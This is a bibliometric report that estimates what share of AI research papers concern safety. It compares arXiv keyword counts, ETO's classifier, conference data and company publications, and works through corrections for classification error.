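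*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks' designers may have understood the subject differently. They also found that the accuracy score from BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had similarly found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the BBQ questions that supply the facts needed to answer.

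These studies examined benchmarks, not papers, so they can't show what fraction of safety papers are really about capability. But the conference data limit how much the two most suspect subfields could inflate safety's share. Alignment training and scalable oversight have 621 papers, or 27% of the safety total. If all 621 appeared in 2024 or later and none were really safety papers, safety's share for 2024 to 2026 would fall from 6.4% to 4.5%, which is still almost five times the 0.9% for 2019 to 2023.

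## How the share differs across arXiv, journals and AI companies

Safety's share can depend as much on which publications are counted as on how safety is defined. Safety makes up about 3% of AI articles in ETO's merged database, but 12.5% of generative AI papers from eleven leading companies and universities. On arXiv, its share was probably between 2.5% and about 8% in 2025, and the available counts can't narrow that range.

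### How many AI papers arXiv holds

arXiv received 136,823 new computer science papers in 2025, according to its *Article statistics for 2025*, almost three times the 47,408 of 2019. Another 15,395 papers in 2025 belonged mainly to other fields, such as statistics, but also appeared under computer science. arXiv calls this cross-listing.

Authors also cross-list papers between computer science categories, so adding up the category totals counts some papers more than once. For example, the first entry in *Authors and titles for 2026*, arXiv's list for its artificial intelligence category, is a paper on helping language models retrieve knowledge. It is also listed under computation and language, another of the six categories CSET uses to define AI research.

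The artificial intelligence category on arXiv is too small to serve as the total for AI papers, because many appear only under machine learning, computer vision or robotics. The category had 4,912 entries in *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), about a third of that month's computer science papers, and 4,580 in *Authors and titles for July 2026*. A proper AI total would count each paper once across all six categories.

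### Counts of safety papers on arXiv

Two attempts in 2026 to count safety papers relied mainly on arXiv, but neither came with an AI total to divide by.

One count was part of a history of the field and used keywords, not a language model, to identify safety papers. A single query searched titles and abstracts for a list of safety phrases, so a paper that matched several phrases was counted once.

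| Year | Safety papers found on arXiv | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

The number of safety papers rose 10.9-fold from 2021 to 2025, while the number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 2.9-fold from 2019 to 2025. Safety's measured share of computer science papers therefore rose at least 3.8-fold from 2021 to 2025, unless arXiv received fewer computer science papers in 2021 than in 2019, which is very unlikely. The conference count shows a change in the same direction. Part of the rise may come from changes in vocabulary, which make keyword searches miss more of the older papers.

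The counts also depend heavily on the choice of keywords. To measure interpretability research, the compiler first searched for the word "interpretability" alone, which caught a large part of general machine learning. Narrower phrases cut the count severalfold, to 657 papers for 2025. A separate search for preference training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Including all of these would put the 2025 total between 3,813, if the main safety query had already caught them all, and 5,590, if it had caught none.

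The other attempt did use a language model. A newcomer to the field wanted a searchable database of safety papers published since 2020, and built it in three steps:

1. Claude, Anthropic's language model, searched for safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers.
2. The database's creator collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all.
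3. Claude read the papers it confidently judged to be about AI safety, about 3,000, then summarised and tagged them.

The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator warns that it is biased towards papers related to the first 350 and probably misses more older papers than recent ones. It also initially included nothing from Distill, an online journal that published some of the best-known early work on interpretability. The keyword search found nearly twice as many papers, about 7,700, for 2021 to 2025 alone.

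The 3,000 safety papers are 38% of the 8,000 candidates. This is roughly the safety share among papers that cite several safety papers, not among all AI papers, most of which don't cite several safety papers.

There is no reliable figure for safety's share of AI papers on arXiv, but the keyword count sets rough limits for 2025. If all 152,218 computer science papers on arXiv, including the cross-listed ones, were about AI, the 3,813 safety papers would be 2.5% of the total. The AI total can't be smaller than the artificial intelligence category alone. If that category made up a third of computer science all year, as it did in October, it had about 49,000 papers and safety's share was at most 7.8%. That upper limit would be somewhat higher if October was an unusually big month for the category, and higher still if all the preference training papers were counted as safety.

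### The limit on review and position papers

arXiv's limit on computer science reviews and position papers also complicates counts for 2026. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice dated 31 October, such papers must first pass peer review and gain acceptance at a journal or conference. Ordinary research papers can still go straight to arXiv. The technology news site 404 Media at first gave the impression that the rule covered any computer science paper still under review, and later corrected its story.

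arXiv's explanation, which HKUST Library quotes in a note for researchers in Hong Kong, is that language models have made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. Submissions had risen across the whole site, but most sharply in computer science.

The rule seems to have had little effect on the total number of new computer science papers. That number fell 17% from October to November, but October was the busiest month of the year, and cross-listed papers from other fields, which the rule didn't target, fell 27%. The monthly average for November and December was only about 3% below the average for the first ten months.

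The effect on safety's share could be larger. Suppose the share is 3% and arXiv turns away all review and position papers. If these make up 10% of safety papers and 5% of the rest, the share falls only to 2.8%. Elazar and Antoniak put the figure at 49% for Computers and Society and 2% for computer vision. If safety research resembled the first and all other AI research resembled the second, the share would fall to 1.6%. Safety research probably lies well between these cases, since much of it consists of experiments on models. Still, anyone comparing arXiv's 2025 and 2026 figures should count review and position papers separately.

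### Applied AI in journals and merged databases

ETO's merged database includes medical journals as well as AI conferences, so its AI total has far more applied research than a conference's does. For example, a hospital team that tests an existing image classifier on chest scans will usually send its paper to a medical journal, not to ICML. Most of this applied research has little to do with safety, so including it lowers the safety share.

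Medicine is the largest applied field for which ETO gives a figure, at roughly 10% of AI research. Tencent, the insurer Ping An and the scanner maker United Imaging Healthcare are among the companies that publish the most on medical AI. Even if none of the medical articles were about safety, removing them would raise ETO's pooled safety share only from about 3.1% to 3.4%.

Medical articles lower safety's share more than they used to, because medicine's AI output rose 213% from 2019 to 2024. If AI research as a whole grew by the 83% estimated earlier for nine countries, and both grew smoothly, medicine went from about 8% of AI articles to 13%. Without medicine, safety's estimated share in 2024 would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%, again assuming that no medical article is about safety.

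That assumption is too strong, because some medical papers, such as a study of racial bias in a diagnostic program, meet ETO's broad definition. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, and classifies 26% of those that mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance as safety and reliability research. The proportion in ETO's data must be much lower, because 26% of its nearly 200,000 medical articles would be about 52,000, nearly all the safety articles ETO found on any subject. But if the proportion is above zero, removing medicine changes the share even less than that assumption implies.

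So medicine can't explain much of the gap between the merged database and the conferences. The gap is also wider than it looks, because the conference count uses a narrow definition. In the earlier example, 1.4% of AI articles in the merged database met a narrow definition in 2024, compared with 4.2% at the conferences. Adding papers with no safety content would lower the share from 4.2% to 1.4% only if those papers made up two-thirds of the database.

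It is unclear whether applied research could fill two-thirds of it, because no separate safety share for journals is available. Journals published about half of all AI publications in Stanford HAI's count for 2024, and researchers apply AI in engineering, finance, farming and many other fields. But some applied research is closely related to safety. ETO counts about 23,000 articles on autonomy, a topic that includes self-driving cars, and some of those concern how to avoid crashes. Dilution by applied work is probably one of the main causes of the gap, but reviewers at the top conferences may also favour safety papers, or safety researchers may prefer those venues.

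### Generative AI papers from companies and universities

The highest share for a large set of papers is 12.5%, from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

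To build the total, the researchers took papers from OpenAlex whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". They added research, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not Meta's. To find the safety papers, they first kept only those containing words such as "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the total. A language model then checked the remaining papers and rejected most of them.

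Their definition covers any technical or policy research that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models more reliable, before or after release. It is broader than ETO's because it includes privacy and public policy, and its testing and evaluation category includes performance benchmarks, which ETO would often treat as ordinary AI research.

| | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
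|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |
| Both | 1,178 | 8,261 | 12.5% |

The original table lists the other papers in a row labelled "All Generative AI", but the total is 9,439 only if that row excludes the safety papers. Taking the label literally gives a safety share of 14.3% instead of 12.5%.

The researchers also adjusted for joint authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. After this adjustment, safety's share is about 12% for the universities and 17% for the companies. The company share mostly reflects Google DeepMind's work, because it accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 adjusted papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have just over 60 each.

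Most of the companies' safety papers deal with alignment or with testing and evaluation. Both subjects grew strongly after 2022, while research on ethics and bias came increasingly from universities. The researchers were most worried about how little anyone published on what happens once people are using the products. They searched all the generative AI papers for eight such subjects, again adjusting for authorship:

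| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Classified as safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
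| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these subjects make up 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Only four papers in the dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, even though companies use both widely. Strauss and colleagues think companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise such harms, and want outside researchers to have access to data on how people use the products. Published papers aren't enough to test that explanation, because companies may study some of these problems without publishing the results.

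The 12.5% and ETO's 3% could easily both be right. The total behind the 12.5% leaves out most research on computer vision, robotics and other AI without language models, and it covers eleven institutions that the researchers chose for their prominence. If 12.5% of the roughly 130,000 articles on large language models in ETO's latest data were about safety, that would be about 16,000 articles, less than a third of ETO's safety total.

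### Company blogs and paper indexes

Safety's share also depends on where a company lists its research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers items from three leading developers' websites: 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The study's author thinks the safety share should be very high. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a smooth curve to each company's share over time.

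Safety's share of publications rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind and fell clearly for Anthropic. Anthropic's fall surprised the author because the company has a reputation for putting safety first. He suggests that the share of its research devoted to safety may not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code have begun to publish more.

Another possible explanation is that the study left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog. A reader listed more than a dozen posts that had appeared only there, including "Subliminal Learning" and "Inoculation Prompting". If Anthropic has moved safety posts from its main blog to this one, the measured share would fall even if the company wrote just as many.

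The samples are small, too. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half of a year's posts were about safety, the 90% margin of error for that year alone would be about 20 percentage points. Fitting a curve across several years reduces the uncertainty, but the ranges for the three companies still overlapped or nearly did.

Comparing the companies with one another is even harder, because a paper index lists papers whether or not they interest the public, while a blog features the research a company wants people to notice. For example, if a company writes 100 papers, ten of them about safety, the safety share in its index is 10%. If its blog features five of the safety papers and ten of the others, the share on the blog is 33%.

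The author makes a similar point and thinks Google DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time spent on safety. One critic replied that even this figure is misleading, because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. The critic added that leading developers publish little of what makes their best models more capable. An index can't show how a company divides its effort on those models.

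### Which estimates can be compared

Comparisons are safest within a single count, between years or groups measured the same way. The conference count, Stanford HAI and PIRA Blog cover overlapping conferences, so comparing their figures gives some idea of how much the definition and method affect the results, but not of how fast safety research has grown.

| Estimate | Publications | Years | What counts as safety | Share | Fair comparison |
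|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | Published 2022 | Three technical areas | 0.8% | None in this table |
| ETO, first edition | Merged database | 2017–2022 | Broad definition | About 2.5% | Later ETO editions, roughly |
| ETO, second edition | Merged database | 2018–2023 | Broad definition | About 2% as published, probably 2.5% to 3% | Other ETO editions, roughly |
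| ETO, latest data | Merged database | 2019–2024 | Broad definition | About 3% | Earlier ETO editions, roughly |
| Conference count | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Narrow definition | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% | One year with another |
| Stanford HAI | Four general AI conferences | 2019–2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | About 8%, flat | One year with another, over the long run |
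| PIRA Blog | ICLR posters | 2026 | Safety, alignment and jailbreaks, with overlapping groups | 17.6% | Other counts of ICLR 2026, to see the effect of definitions |
| Keyword count | arXiv | 2025 | Safety phrases in the title or abstract | Between 2.5% and about 8% | None until there is an AI total |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | Broad definition plus privacy, policy and benchmarks | 12.5% | Companies with universities |
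| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Two company blogs and one paper index | 2016–2025 | Titles that suggest safety | Trends only | Each company with its own earlier years |

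## How classification errors change a small percentage

A classifier's mistakes matter most when the category is rare. If ETO's classifier had a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly labeled 1% of non-safety AI articles as safety, about 18,000 of the roughly 56,000 safety articles in its latest data would be mistakes. Overcounting all AI articles by 1% would have little effect, changing a true share of 3% to 2.97%.

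### How ETO built its safety classifier

ETO built the classifier in five steps:

1. Staff gathered articles that might be about safety, including AI articles from the merged corpus and recent papers from safety-related conferences, workshops and online repositories. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these and marked each as safety or not.
2. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles. They agreed with the first label 75% of the time.
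3. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole collection into 15% for writing rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training.
4. ETO wrote 83 rules for labelling articles automatically. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates, and the other 14 used groups of similarly worded articles. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the articles set aside for writing them.
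5. The rules' combined votes gave each article a rough label. About five rules applied to the average article, and they conflicted on about a tenth of articles. ETO then trained a statistical model, a logistic regression, on the rough labels.

On the test articles, the model had 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall for safety. These scores come from a small sample. If ETO split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, only about 420 were in the test set and perhaps 130 of those were about safety. Chance could then move either score up or down by about seven percentage points.

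### Correcting the measured share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the two ways an article can get a safety label. It can be a safety article that the classifier found, or another article that the classifier mislabelled:

**measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)**

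*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to solve this for the true share:

**true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)**

ETO's latest data give a measured share of about 3%. With a recall of 79.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the true share is (3 − 1) / (79.8 − 1), or about 2.5%. Other false positive rates give quite different answers:

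| False positive rate | True share | Precision across all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 34% |

If the false positive rate is about 0.6%, the number of other articles mislabelled as safety equals the number of safety articles missed, and the measured 3% is correct. The rate can't be above 3%, because ETO would then have labelled more than 3% of AI articles as safety even if none were about safety.

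Recall affects the estimate less than the false positive rate does. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, a recall of 70% gives a true share of 2.9% and a recall of 90% gives 2.2%. A 20-point difference in recall therefore changes the estimate about as much as a half-point difference in the false positive rate.

Only small percentages are this sensitive to classification errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Its example is a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 80% of the answers are right, the grader marks 78% as right, which is close, but if only 3% are right, it marks 32% as right.

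### Why the test scores may not carry over

ETO's documentation doesn't give a false positive rate, but its other scores imply one. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and an average of 82.5% across both classes. If that is the usual simple average, the F1 score for the other articles was 88.7%. For these scores to be consistent, about 31% of the test articles must have been about safety, and the classifier must have mislabelled about 13% of the rest.

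A false positive rate of 13% can't hold for AI research as a whole. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 articles from each source if it did:

| Source of 1,000 articles | Safety articles | Safety articles found | Other articles mislabelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's test set | 309 | 247 | 91 | 73% |
| All AI research, if 3% is about safety | 30 | 24 | 127 | 16% |

Precision falls sharply in the second row, even though the classifier judges each kind of article just as accurately, because there are far more ordinary articles to mislabel and far fewer safety articles to find. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this effect. The same effect explains why a positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm.

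Under the assumptions in the second row, ETO would have labelled about 15% of AI articles as safety. It labelled about 3%, so its classifier must have a much lower false positive rate on AI research as a whole than on its test articles. This is probably because ETO chose many of the test articles for being close to the topic of safety, while most AI articles, such as a paper on a faster robot gripper, are easy to rule out.

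It is unknown how much easier the ordinary articles are to classify. For precision to stay at 73%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 13% to about 0.8%. The true share would then be about 2.7%.

Recall might also be lower outside the test set. A paper from a safety workshop probably uses the field's usual terms, but a study of unreliable sensors in an engineering journal may not, so the classifier could miss it. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the true share would be 4.2%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the correction needs unbiased accuracy estimates for each application, and ETO's test set doesn't provide them.

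Aiken and colleagues tested CSET's classifiers on random samples and found precision of 88% for research on language models and 86% for research on computer chips. The quickest check for safety would be to read a random 400 of the articles that ETO labels as safety. This would measure precision to within about five percentage points, and so the false positive rate to within about 0.15 points. Measuring recall would take much more reading, because the missed articles are scattered among nearly two million others.

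Even a classifier that copied the staff's judgement perfectly would leave some doubt. ETO's scores imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of test articles, while the second group of researchers matched them on 75%. Unless those 256 articles were unusually hard, people applying the same written definition disagree with each other more often than the classifier disagrees with the staff.

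### Errors that distort the trend

Missing the same fraction of safety articles every year doesn't change the measured growth rate, but a constant false positive rate adds roughly the same amount to every year's share, which makes growth look slower. Assuming smooth growth, the figures in ETO's first edition imply that the share rose from 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022, nearly doubling. If the false positive rate was 1% throughout, the true share rose from 0.9% to 2.8%, roughly tripling.

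Changes in recall can hide growth altogether. Suppose safety's true share rises from 2% to 2.7%, but researchers adopt new terms and recall falls from 80% to 60%. Ignoring false positives, the measured share is 1.6% in both years:

**2% × 80% = 1.6%, and 2.7% × 60% = 1.62%**

ETO's classifier could miss recent safety papers. ETO launched the Research Almanac in May 2023, and its log of major changes mentions no later retraining of the safety classifier. The articles that staff labelled to train the classifier therefore predate most of the recent work on language models, and a 2024 paper on jailbreaks may have little vocabulary in common with them.

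The rules that used publication year could have the opposite effect. ETO included the year to help separate safety articles from others, which makes sense if recent articles are more likely to be about safety. But the model could then have learned to favour terms common in recent articles, even those on other subjects. To produce the entire estimated rise from 1.7% to 3.2%, the false positive rate would have to increase by about 1.5 points, and nearly half of the articles labelled as safety in 2022 would be mislabelled. That seems too large an effect to come from publication year alone, but only retraining the model without those rules would show whether it is.

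### Keywords and reading lists that go out of date

Older counts show how easily the collection method can shape a trend. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar) for papers published from 1985 to 2019. They wrote separate keyword queries for subjects such as explainability, fairness and value alignment, adjusted each query in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, then used the same queries in the other two databases.

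Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in research since 2015, driven mostly by interpretability and explainability. They did not calculate safety's share of AI papers.

Checking the results in this way measures precision among the papers counted, but it can't show which relevant papers the queries missed. The value alignment query, for example, required the word "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper on alignment that didn't use that word. Juric and colleagues left out verifiability because they couldn't find a query that gave relevant enough results. They also acknowledged that their queries could produce both overestimates and underestimates.

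The queries would work even less well today because none of them includes "jailbreak", "red-teaming" or "scalable oversight". Running the same searches every year would keep the method consistent, but recall would probably fall. Aiken and colleagues call this the risk of keyword queries "going stale".

Outdated reading lists can make a growing field appear to shrink. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected alignment papers partly from existing lists of the literature, and the number on arXiv appeared to fall after 2020. Many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated, so they contained few newer papers. A wider set collected directly from arXiv showed a rise instead.

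If a list includes 60% of the papers from one year but only 20% of those from two years later, the count will halve even if the true number has grown by 50%. The team noticed the problem because a sudden decline in alignment research was implausible, but a false rise would have been easier to believe.

### Errors in the conference count

The conference researchers' language model reads each abstract instead of matching a fixed list of words, so new vocabulary should cause fewer errors. But it still makes mistakes, and nobody has published its error rate. The researchers say they revised the model's instructions to make the classification fair by their own criteria, but they report no precision or recall and no comparison with human labels.

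*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that researchers who use language models as judges routinely report the models' raw scores without correcting them or giving confidence intervals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends having people label a sample of the same items and using the model's errors on that sample to correct the total.

The language model labelled only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate that year was 0.3%. At the same rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes.

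The rate may have been higher in 2026, however. In 2019 the conferences accepted few papers on large language models. By 2026 they accepted a great many, and a paper on preference training or hallucinations is much easier to mistake for safety research than one on image compression. If recall was 80% in 2026, the measured 8.3% would correspond to these true shares:

| False positive rate in 2026 | True share in 2026 |
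|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 9.3% |
| 3% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 7% | 1.8% |

Classification errors make the share quite uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise. For the true share in 2026 to be only 1.5%, the figure measured for 2023, the false positive rate would have to be a little over 7%. About 850 of the 999 safety labels would then be wrong, and anyone browsing the published list would probably notice.

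Missed papers from the early years can't easily explain the rise either. If safety's share had already been 8.3% in 2019, the conferences would have accepted about 225 safety papers that year, and the language model would have found only nine of them. It is more believable that the model missed fewer papers, but that would shrink the 25-fold rise without removing it.

A single accuracy figure for all eight years wouldn't show how much the share rose, because the language model's errors may have changed over that time. People would need to label samples from early and late years separately, without seeing the model's labels. For 2026, they could read 200 of the papers that the model labelled as safety and estimate the share labelled correctly to within about seven percentage points. For 2019, it would be more useful to sample the 2,692 papers that the model put in other classes, especially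 reliability, where older work on adversarial examples probably ended up.
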